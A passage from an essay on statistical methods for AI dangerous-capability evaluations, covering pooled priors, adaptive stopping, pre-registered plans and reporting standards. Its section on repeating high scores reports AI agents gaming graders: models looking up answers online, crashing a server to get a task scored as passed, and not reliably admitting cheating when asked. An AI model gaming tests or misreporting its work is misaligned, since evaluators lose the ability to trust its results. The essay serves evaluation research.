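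The simulations don't test what happens when this assumption fails. They draw every school's true effect from a bell curve, as the pooled model assumes, so no school comes from outside the population. Gelman and colleagues also had social science in mind, where effects are seldom exactly zero. They accept that true zeros can make sense in genetics, where there may be a few real effects among many null ones. A dangerous-capability suite may be more like genetics, because a model that lacks a necessary skill can have a success rate of practically zero.

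They prefer to judge methods by errors of sign and errors of magnitude. An error of magnitude can mean calling a small effect large, as when someone reports a lucky score as a capability, or calling a large effect small, as in masking.

### High scores that repeat

Repeating a test many times averages out luck, but it may not remove the effect of a fault in the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how AI agents passed tests without the intended skill. The tests were run at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the task.

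CAISI found both in its hacking tests. In Cybench, an agent submits a secret string, called a flag, to prove that it has broken into a system. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a particular known weakness in a server. One task required a request designed to put the server into an endless loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program counted that as a success.

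Faults in a benchmark can cause false passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, because the grader checked only that the environment hadn't changed. In WebArena, a test of how well agents use websites, a language model used as the judge marked empty replies correct on some tasks. Faults can also cause false failures. In the Chrome browser section of another benchmark, OSWorld, 13 of 46 problems no longer worked because websites had changed.

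More attempts can't show whether a model succeeds 60% of the time through a shortcut or through skill. We would expect 12 successes in 20 further attempts either way, so no result would change the odds between the two explanations. Testing another model may not help either, since several models found the same loopholes in particular CVE-Bench tasks. Even the best prior can't correct the mistake of treating a shortcut as skill, because the task's success rate really is high.

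It is hard to say how common such false successes are. Hamin and Edelman give lower bounds of 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench and 0.1% to 0.3% for each type of cheating on two other benchmarks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of shortcuts, or of openings for them, in 67.0% of runs on one benchmark and 66.7% of tasks on another. In paired comparisons, they measured score inflation of 0.45 to 1.00, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures depend on the benchmark, so an average rate is a poor guide to any one critical task.

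Evaluators therefore have to read the records of the successful attempts, because asking the model whether it cheated isn't enough. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking a recorded success against the saved steps, the grading code and repeated runs, and grading it again independently.

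For the critical task, this means reading six records. Suppose four of the six successes used a leaked answer. Counting those four as failures gives a rate of 2 in 10, or 20%. Leaving them out gives 2 in the remaining 6, or 33%, which is fairer because nobody knows whether the model would have succeeded without the leak.

Some shortcuts are also evidence of danger. A real attacker wouldn't find a flag published online, but they might use any method that crashes a server. If a shortcut would work in a real attack, the evaluators should report it as a separate ability.

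### The cost of each mistake

Once the evaluators have ruled out such faults, they still have to decide whether the evidence justifies raising concern. Let *p* be the probability that the true success rate is above the level of concern. Raising concern wrongly has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Raising concern is therefore cheaper when

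$$p>\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 1/51, or about 2%.

For the critical task with 6 successes in 10, the result depends heavily on the level of concern. The last column gives the smallest cost ratio at which the pooled analysis would raise concern.

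| Level of concern | Probability of a higher rate, pooled with Beta(1, 14) | Probability, task alone | A miss must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 73% | 87 times a false alarm |
| 40% | 9.6% | 90% | 9 times |
| 30% | 39% | 98% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 81% | Over 99% | 0.2 times |

With a cost ratio of 50, the pooled analysis easily justifies concern if the threshold is a 20% success rate, but not if it is 50%. The data, the prior and the 28% estimate are the same in both cases. Evaluators who argue about the prior may therefore be overlooking the choice of threshold, which matters just as much. If one success in five attempts would be enough for serious harm, a 50% threshold hides the danger more than pooling does.

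The same pooled posterior also gives a 94% probability of at least one success in the next ten attempts. A report could truthfully give 28%, 1.1% or 94%, and each would leave readers with a very different impression.

Evaluators might also want pooling when the threshold for raising concern is low. Suppose the level of concern is a 20% success rate, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the model fails all ten attempts at the critical task. If the task is analysed alone with a flat prior, the probability that the model's success rate is above 20% is still 8.6%, so the rule would raise concern about a model that had never succeeded. The evaluators would need 17 failures in a row to bring that probability below the threshold of about 2%. With the pooled prior, ten failures bring it down to 0.5%.

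Even with pooling, a single success in ten gives 3.3% and triggers the alarm. An ordinary task from the Beta(1, 14) population has a 42% chance of at least one success, so evaluators who applied this rule to all twelve tasks would almost always raise at least one alarm. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to more tests, but it would be a serious problem if every alarm delayed a model's release.

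Unequal stakes also weaken the case for pooling based on total error. Morris and Lysy point out that if errors about some hospitals matter much more than errors about others, the James–Stein formula is no longer guaranteed to give a lower weighted total error than separate estimates. For any given set of weights, some pooling formula does guarantee this, but it can do worse than separate estimates under different weights. Evaluators who give the critical task extra weight would therefore have to agree on that weight before choosing a formula.

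The evaluators can repeat the test before deciding whether to raise an alarm, and an unnecessary repeat wastes only the price of the attempts. AISI paid $10 per attempt in its study of inference scaling, and at that price 20 more attempts cost $200. If the probability of a dangerous rate is 1.1% and the repeat would probably reveal it, the extra attempts are worthwhile when a miss would cost more than about $20,000. A serious cyberattack could easily cost far more, so even the pooled analysis that didn't raise an alarm would justify the repeat.

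### Twenty more attempts

More attempts will usually show whether the high score was luck. If the true rate is about 28%, as the pooled estimate implies, the model should succeed in 5 or 6 of 20 further attempts, compared with about 12 if the observed rate is right.

Suppose the evaluators accept the higher reading when the model succeeds at least 9 times:

| True rate | Expected successes in 20 | Chance of 9 or more |
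|---|---|---|
| 28% | 5.6 | 8% |
| 60% | 12 | 94% |

Twelve successes would favour a true success rate of 60% over one of 28% by about 85 to 1, and six would favour 28% by about 39 to 1. Eight or nine successes would not clearly favour either rate, but the chance of getting eight or nine is less than 15% under either one.

A good result in the new attempts also reduces the influence of the prior. Twelve more successes would bring the total to 18 in 30. The Beta(1, 14) prior would then give an estimate of 42% and a probability of about 15% that the true rate is above 50%, well over the 2% bar. The mixture prior with a starting weight of 10% would give an estimate of 59%.

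The new attempts also avoid the bias of picking out the best score. The first ten may have caught the evaluators' attention only because they went unusually well, but nobody selected the next 20 for their results. So an evaluator who doesn't trust any prior can use the new attempts alone, though that throws away some information.

This is especially useful for a moderate score, for which none of the priors helped much. Suppose the highest-scoring of 60 tasks had 3 successes in 10 attempts. The chance of 4 or more successes in 20 new attempts is 1.6% if the task's true success rate is 5%, and 89% if it is 30%.

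Repeating only the tasks with high scores is much cheaper than adding attempts to every task. Twenty attempts at one task cost $200, while ten more at each of 60 tasks would cost $6,000. But this approach can correct only false alarms. If the true success rate at the critical task is 10%, the model has a 35% chance of failing all ten original attempts, and then nobody would repeat the test. Evaluators should therefore commit, before seeing any results, to giving the critical task extra attempts even if its first score is low.

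### Does adaptive testing favour a surprising task?

Software can determine during an evaluation which tasks need more attempts. Optstop, Pilditch's tool for AISI, does this by stopping when estimates are precise enough, and it applies its rules to both individual tasks and groups of tasks.

For a single task, Pilditch calculates a 97% interval for the success rate and stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. A surprising task with mixed results therefore gets more attempts. If the chosen width is 30 percentage points, testing stops after about 8 attempts on a task the model always completes, but needs nearly 50 on a task with a 60% success rate.

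However, the tool can only cancel attempts that the evaluators have planned. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that a group whose results remain uncertain runs to its full planned budget. If the plan allows ten attempts per task, the surprising task still gets at most ten.

The rule for groups can make it harder to tell whether the surprising task's high score is luck. A group usually contains all the tasks in one benchmark for one AI model. The tool fits a hierarchical model to the group and calculates an interval for the group's average success rate. When that interval is narrow enough, the tool cancels all the group's remaining attempts, even for tasks whose own rates are still very uncertain. A second rule stops the group when further attempts no longer make the interval much narrower.

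In one of Pilditch's validation tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, attempted 200 difficult mathematics problems, with ten attempts planned for each, and solved about 5%. With a target width of 5 percentage points, the tool would have stopped after 318 of the 2,000 attempts, an average of 1.6 per problem, and the average score would have changed by less than one percentage point. But if the model had been able to solve one unusual problem 60% of the time, the evaluators would have seen only one or two attempts at it.

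In another test, on a writing benchmark with continuous scores, the tool would have stopped after trying 54 of the 200 items once each, leaving the other 146 untested. If one of the 200 had been critical and the order had been random, the chance of skipping it would have been 73%.

By a rough calculation, the same target width would stop the evaluation of the 60-task suite after about three attempts per task. If the model succeeded in two of its three attempts at the critical task, the Beta(1, 14) prior would give an estimate of (1 + 2)/(15 + 3), or 17%. Stopping early would therefore strengthen the shrinkage and leave fewer attempts to study.

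Pilditch includes a safeguard against missing rare successes by stopping early. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a true rate of about 1%, this delayed stopping from attempt 120 to attempt 910 of 2,000. The safeguard is useful for a model that fails almost everywhere, but it wouldn't delay the decision to stop the group in the 60-task suite, where the average is 2.8%. A 60% success rate on one task would keep the average at 1% or higher in any suite of up to 60 tasks, even if the model failed every attempt at the others.

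The tool is still suitable for its main purpose, measuring average performance efficiently. Across nine validation settings, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts with little change in the overall scores. Pilditch also warns that broad groups can hide differences between tasks, and he lets evaluators define their own groups, for example with a "safety-critical" label. If the critical task has its own group, results on other tasks can't cause its testing to stop early.

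Evaluators can also write their own rule. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to the institute's testing software, suggests skipping repeats after consistent results or concentrating on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. For the twelve-task suite, evaluators could plan 30 attempts at every task, stop an ordinary task if its first ten attempts all fail, and always complete the critical one. The nine tasks with no successes would use 90 attempts and the other three would use 90, for a total of 180. That is half the number needed to run every task 30 times, and the critical task would get its 20 extra attempts automatically.

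## What should an analysis plan fix in advance?

After seeing 6 successes in 10 attempts at the critical task, an evaluator could defend a starting weight of 1% or 50%, and that choice can decide whether they raise a concern. Evaluators can remove this freedom by writing down the analysis before anyone sees the scores. Clinical trial researchers do this routinely. Hong and colleagues also registered a plan for their laboratory trial, although they added the pooled model afterwards.

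A plan can still change while the outcomes are hidden. Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial had ended, because participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed. They made the change before unblinding the results, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour one group. In an AI evaluation, one person could keep the scores from the others until they have settled the analysis.

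### The choices to write down

The plan should name the critical tasks, so that evaluators don't have to correct those tasks' scores for luck across the whole suite, and state whether analysts will pool each one with the rest. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, defines outcomes as exchangeable if seeing their values without the labels wouldn't help anyone guess the labels. To decide whether to pool, evaluators can imagine a shuffled list of scores and ask whether they could match any of them to its task better than chance. If they would confidently assign the lowest score to the 20-hour network attack, that task doesn't belong in a simple pool.

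The plan also has to name the task groups and the task features the analysis will model, such as the time each task takes a human. The FDA likewise suggests modelling known causes of differences between patient groups before pooling. Twelve tasks can probably support one or two such features. These choices belong in the plan because an analyst who tries many groupings after the test can usually find one whose average gives the preferred answer. For the same reason, the plan should state how the analysts will count refusals and successes that used a leaked answer.

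The plan should describe the population distribution in terms that non-statisticians can dispute. For example, Beta(1, 14) implies that 95% of tasks have success rates between 0.2% and 23%, which a hacking expert can accept or reject. The FDA also recommends reporting a prior's effective sample size, the number of patients whose data would carry the same information, and mentions comparing it with the total information. With Beta(1, 14) and ten attempts per task, the prior supplies 60% of that total. If the analysts instead estimate the spread from the data, the plan should state the prior for the spread and what they will do if the estimate is zero. If they base the prior on an older model's results, they should choose the method before looking at those results, as the FDA suggests for earlier trials.

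The plan should give each critical task its own mixture weight, explain why the task may be an exception, and list a few alternative weights for comparison. For the twelve-task suite, suppose the evaluators choose a weight of 50% for the critical task and 10% for each of the others, with Beta(1, 14) as the common part and a flat distribution as the broad part. Suppose they also set the level of concern at a success rate of 25%.

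They also have to decide which quantity to report. For a named task, it is the probability that the true rate exceeds the level of concern. For the suite, it is the probability that at least one task does, which depends much more on pooling. Suppose the model fails all ten attempts at every task. Analysed alone with a flat prior, each task still has a 4.2% chance of a rate above 25%, and across twelve tasks these chances add up to

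$$1-(1-0.042)^{12}\approx 40\%$$

The figure is 1.2% with Beta(1, 14) for every task and 2.0% with the 10% mixture. Without pooling, evaluators could rarely rule out a hidden capability somewhere in a suite, even after 120 failures in a row.

Last, the plan should state when a task will be retested. The critical task gets 30 attempts regardless of its results. Any other task gets 20 more attempts if the probability that its rate is above 25% reaches 5%. This threshold suits evaluators who consider a miss 19 times as bad as an unnecessary retest. Under the 10% mixture, two successes in ten attempts give a probability of 7.7%, which triggers a retest, while one success gives 1.6%. An ordinary task has a 16% chance of reaching two successes, so the evaluators should expect to retest about two of the eleven, which would cost around $360 at $10 per attempt. If one of the eleven had a true rate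 of 40%, it would escape the retest about 5% of the time.

### Planting a capability

Evaluators can test the plan on simulated data before they use it. They give the critical task a known high success rate and draw the other tasks' rates from the common population. Then they generate ten attempts per task, run the whole analysis and record whether the result raises concern. After a thousand repetitions, they can estimate the miss rate, the share of runs that raise no concern, to within about three percentage points.

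The FDA distinguishes the design prior, which supplies the true values in a simulation, from the analysis prior, which analysts use on the resulting data. If evaluators used Beta(1, 14) for both, they would learn almost nothing about masking, because only one task in 16,384 would have a true rate above 50%. They would have to simulate about 1,400 twelve-task suites to expect one such task, so they have to deliberately give a task a high true rate in the simulation.

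In the table, the analysis raises concern when a task's rate is more likely than not to be above 25%. With a fixed prior, only the critical task's own score matters, so the binomial formula gives the exact miss rates. The three rows with an estimated spread keep the other tasks' scores from the earlier examples, but a full simulation would vary those too. The last column shows how often an ordinary task from Beta(1, 14) would raise concern. About 2% of such tasks do have rates above 25%, so some of those alarms are correct.

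| Analysis | Successes needed | Misses a true rate of 60% | Misses a true rate of 40% | Alarms for an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone, flat prior | 3 of 10 | 1% | 17% | 6% |
| Beta(1, 14), fixed | 6 of 10 | 37% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Spread estimated from 12 tasks | 4 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 2% |
| Spread estimated from 60 tasks | 5 of 10 | 17% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Spread estimated from 300 tasks | 7 of 10 | 62% | 95% | 0.03% |
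| Mixture, weight 10% | 4 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 2% |
| Mixture, weight 50% | 3 of 10 | 1% | 17% | 6% |
| Beta(1, 14), fixed, 30 attempts | 11 of 30 | 0.3% | 29% | 0.7% |
| Mixture, weight 50%, 30 attempts | 8 of 30 | Below 0.1% | 4% | 3% |

Evaluators using the fixed prior would miss a 40% success rate five times out of six. If they saw that figure beforehand, they would presumably change the prior, run more attempts or lower the threshold for raising concern. With a threshold of 10% probability, 3 successes in 10 attempts would be enough to raise concern under the fixed prior, and the miss rate for a 40% capability would fall to 17%. With a 50% weight, running 30 attempts instead of 10 reduces both misses and false alarms.

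### Checking the fitted model

Once the scores are in, analysts can check whether the highest one is plausible under their model. For a Beta(1, 14) population, the chance that a task succeeds at least six times in ten is

$$\frac{10\cdot 9\cdot 8\cdot 7\cdot 6\cdot 5}{24\cdot 23\cdot 22\cdot 21\cdot 20\cdot 19}\approx 0.16\%$$

The chance that at least one of the twelve tasks does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹², or about 2%. A result that improbable is good reason to doubt that all twelve tasks come from this population.

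The check gets weaker as the suite grows. The chance that at least one task produces such a result by luck is 9% with 60 tasks and 37% with 300. At 37%, the result would probably not raise concern. For a task the plan names, analysts should therefore use the single-task figure of 0.16%, which doesn't depend on the size of the suite.

It also fails if the analysts have estimated the spread from the same scores. In the twelve-task suite, the high score widens the estimated population so much that a score of 6 or more somewhere in the suite has a 38% chance. To avoid this, they can refit the model repeatedly, leaving out a different task each time:

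| Task left out | Mean of the remaining tasks | Estimated spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 16 points |
| One with 0 of 10 | 7.3% | 17 points |
| One with 1 of 10 | 6.4% | 17 points |
| The critical task | 1.8% | 0 points |

Eleven of the twelve refits hardly change the spread, and the twelfth reduces it to zero. So all the evidence that the tasks differ comes from the critical task, and a single wide population poorly describes eleven similar tasks and one exception. A lucky score on the critical task would produce the same pattern, so the refits can't show that the capability is real. But they do show which result the analysis depends on, and they require no new attempts.

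Analysts should make these comparisons task by task. Hong and colleagues fitted four models that gave broadly similar estimates of the average effect of AI help but different estimates for individual tasks. An analyst who checked only the average would have found it robust and learned little about any one task.

### Why average predictive fit can choose the wrong model

Analysts often choose between models by how well each predicts the data, as Hong and colleagues did with cross-validation. The usual score is a sum of log probabilities, so one task contributes only one term, and the other tasks can outweigh it.

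Beta(1, 14) alone and the mixture that gives every task a 10% weight on the broad part are both fixed before the test, so their predictions don't use any of the results. The mixture makes the critical task's 6 of 10 about eight times as probable as Beta(1, 14) does, which raises the score by 2.13. But it also reserves some probability for high results on every other task, so it predicts low results slightly less well. Its score falls by 0.088 for each task with no successes and 0.066 for each task with one.

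In the twelve-task suite, these losses add up to 0.93, and the mixture scores better overall by 1.20. The standard error of that difference, calculated from how much it varies between tasks, is about 2.2, so many analysts would call the two models equally good and keep the simpler one. In the 60-task suite, the losses add up to 4.96, and the simple prior scores better overall by 2.84. An analyst who went by the total would choose the model that estimates 28% for the critical task instead of 55%.

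The score is right about the average task, since a 10% weight implies about six unusual tasks in a suite of 60 and only one appeared. But the evaluators want to know about a particular task. They can look at that task's own term in the sum, or they can give a broad part only to the named task, which keeps the gain of 2.13 without lowering the score on the others.

### Reporting the results side by side

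Readers can see the effect of pooling if a report gives the raw counts next to the pooled and unpooled estimates. Suppose the model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the critical task in the twelve-task suite. The choice of prior matters most for moderate results like this one. Each cell gives the estimated success rate, followed in brackets by the probability that the true rate is above 25%.

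| Tasks | Successes | Alone, flat prior | Beta(1, 14) only | Planned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical task | 3 of 10 | 33% (71%) | 16% (12%) | 28% (53%) |
| Two tasks | 1 of 10 | 17% (20%) | 8% (0.9%) | 8% (1.6%) |
| Nine tasks | 0 of 10 | 8% (4%) | 4% (0.1%) | 4% (0.2%) |

The two pooled columns nearly agree for the ordinary tasks, but for the critical task the estimates fall on both sides of the level of concern, which shows that the conclusion depends on how similar the tasks are. Readers who saw only the third column would have no reason to suspect this. If the report also gives the raw counts, readers who disagree with the prior can substitute another.

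### What the FDA and STREAM ask for

In January 2026, the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance for companies that want to use Bayesian methods as the main analysis of a drug trial. It recommends that companies specify the full prior in advance and justify it, including any contrary evidence. They should also simulate what happens when the new data conflict with the prior, plan analyses with other reasonable priors, and report how much the conclusions change. The FDA describes mixture priors as a simple way to reduce borrowing when the data disagree, and says the main difficulty is choosing the weights. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcome many features of the draft.

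Most of this carries over to AI evaluations, but there the typical danger is missing a real effect rather than seeing a false one. One of the FDA's examples is a trial in children that borrows from successful trials in adults, where too much borrowing could make an ineffective drug look effective. Simulations of conflict for that trial should therefore include the case in which the drug has no effect in children. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need to simulate one real success among many failures. The FDA also doesn't mention checking the highest subgroup result or refitting the model leaving out each subgroup in turn, though its general advice to check the model against the data allows both.

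*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how AI developers report their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each. For full credit, developers have to state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they set those ranges before or after the test. They also have to give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and say what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Reed and two co-authors (2025) have used the criteria to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

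None of the criteria covers pooling or priors, and the summary statistics can hide a high success rate on a single task. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, and in their example the maximum is the best score over a full run of the benchmark. In the twelve-task suite, the mean is 6.7%, and the best of the ten runs would score between 8% and 25%, depending on how many of the eight successes fell in the same run. A report could give both figures correctly without revealing that the model completes one task 60% of the time. McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to plot the full distribution of results but don't require it. A short addition to the criteria would close this gap by requiring developers to report the number of successes on each critical task and, if they pooled the results, the prior and the unpooled estimate.

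### Objections to a detailed plan

One objection is that a Bayesian plan gives developers more ways to get the answer they want. Registration alone doesn't remove this risk, because a developer who expects an awkward result can register a narrow prior months ahead, and the plan will make it look rigorous. Publishing the planted-capability miss rates helps, because most outsiders can't judge a prior on a spread but can see the problem with a method that misses a 60% success rate 37% of the time. An independent evaluator could also choose the planted rates, so that the developer can't pick only rates the plan detects easily.

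Another concern is how much work a plan takes. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance* reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, worried that companies might find the draft's expectations for priors, documentation and sensitivity analyses too burdensome. AI developers often test models under greater time pressure than drug companies do. But with fixed priors, a spreadsheet can do every calculation in the table of miss rates, and evaluators can reuse a plan for the next model after reviewing the prior.

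For a named critical task, it is largely enough to report the raw count and interval. In the table of miss rates, the flat prior and the 50% mixture both need 3 successes in 10 attempts, or 8 in 30, so the simple analysis leads to the same decision and is easier to explain. Pooling is more useful for tasks that nobody named, and for judging whether any task in the suite exceeds the level of concern, where separate analysis gave a 40% probability even though every attempt had failed. A sensible compromise is to report the critical tasks on their own and pool the rest.

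Publishing task-level results can also be dangerous. If a table shows that a model fails at four steps of an attack and succeeds at the fifth, an attacker learns where the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from an association of AI developers, places key high-level findings of biological safety tests in the public tier but reserves detailed analysis of results for trusted networks. Under STREAM, developers can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement about them in the report. Developers could publish the counts under neutral labels such as "task 7" and tell that party which task each label refers to. If even the existence of one high score is too sensitive to publish, the independent party can check the unpooled results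 and state publicly whether pooling changed any conclusion about a critical task.
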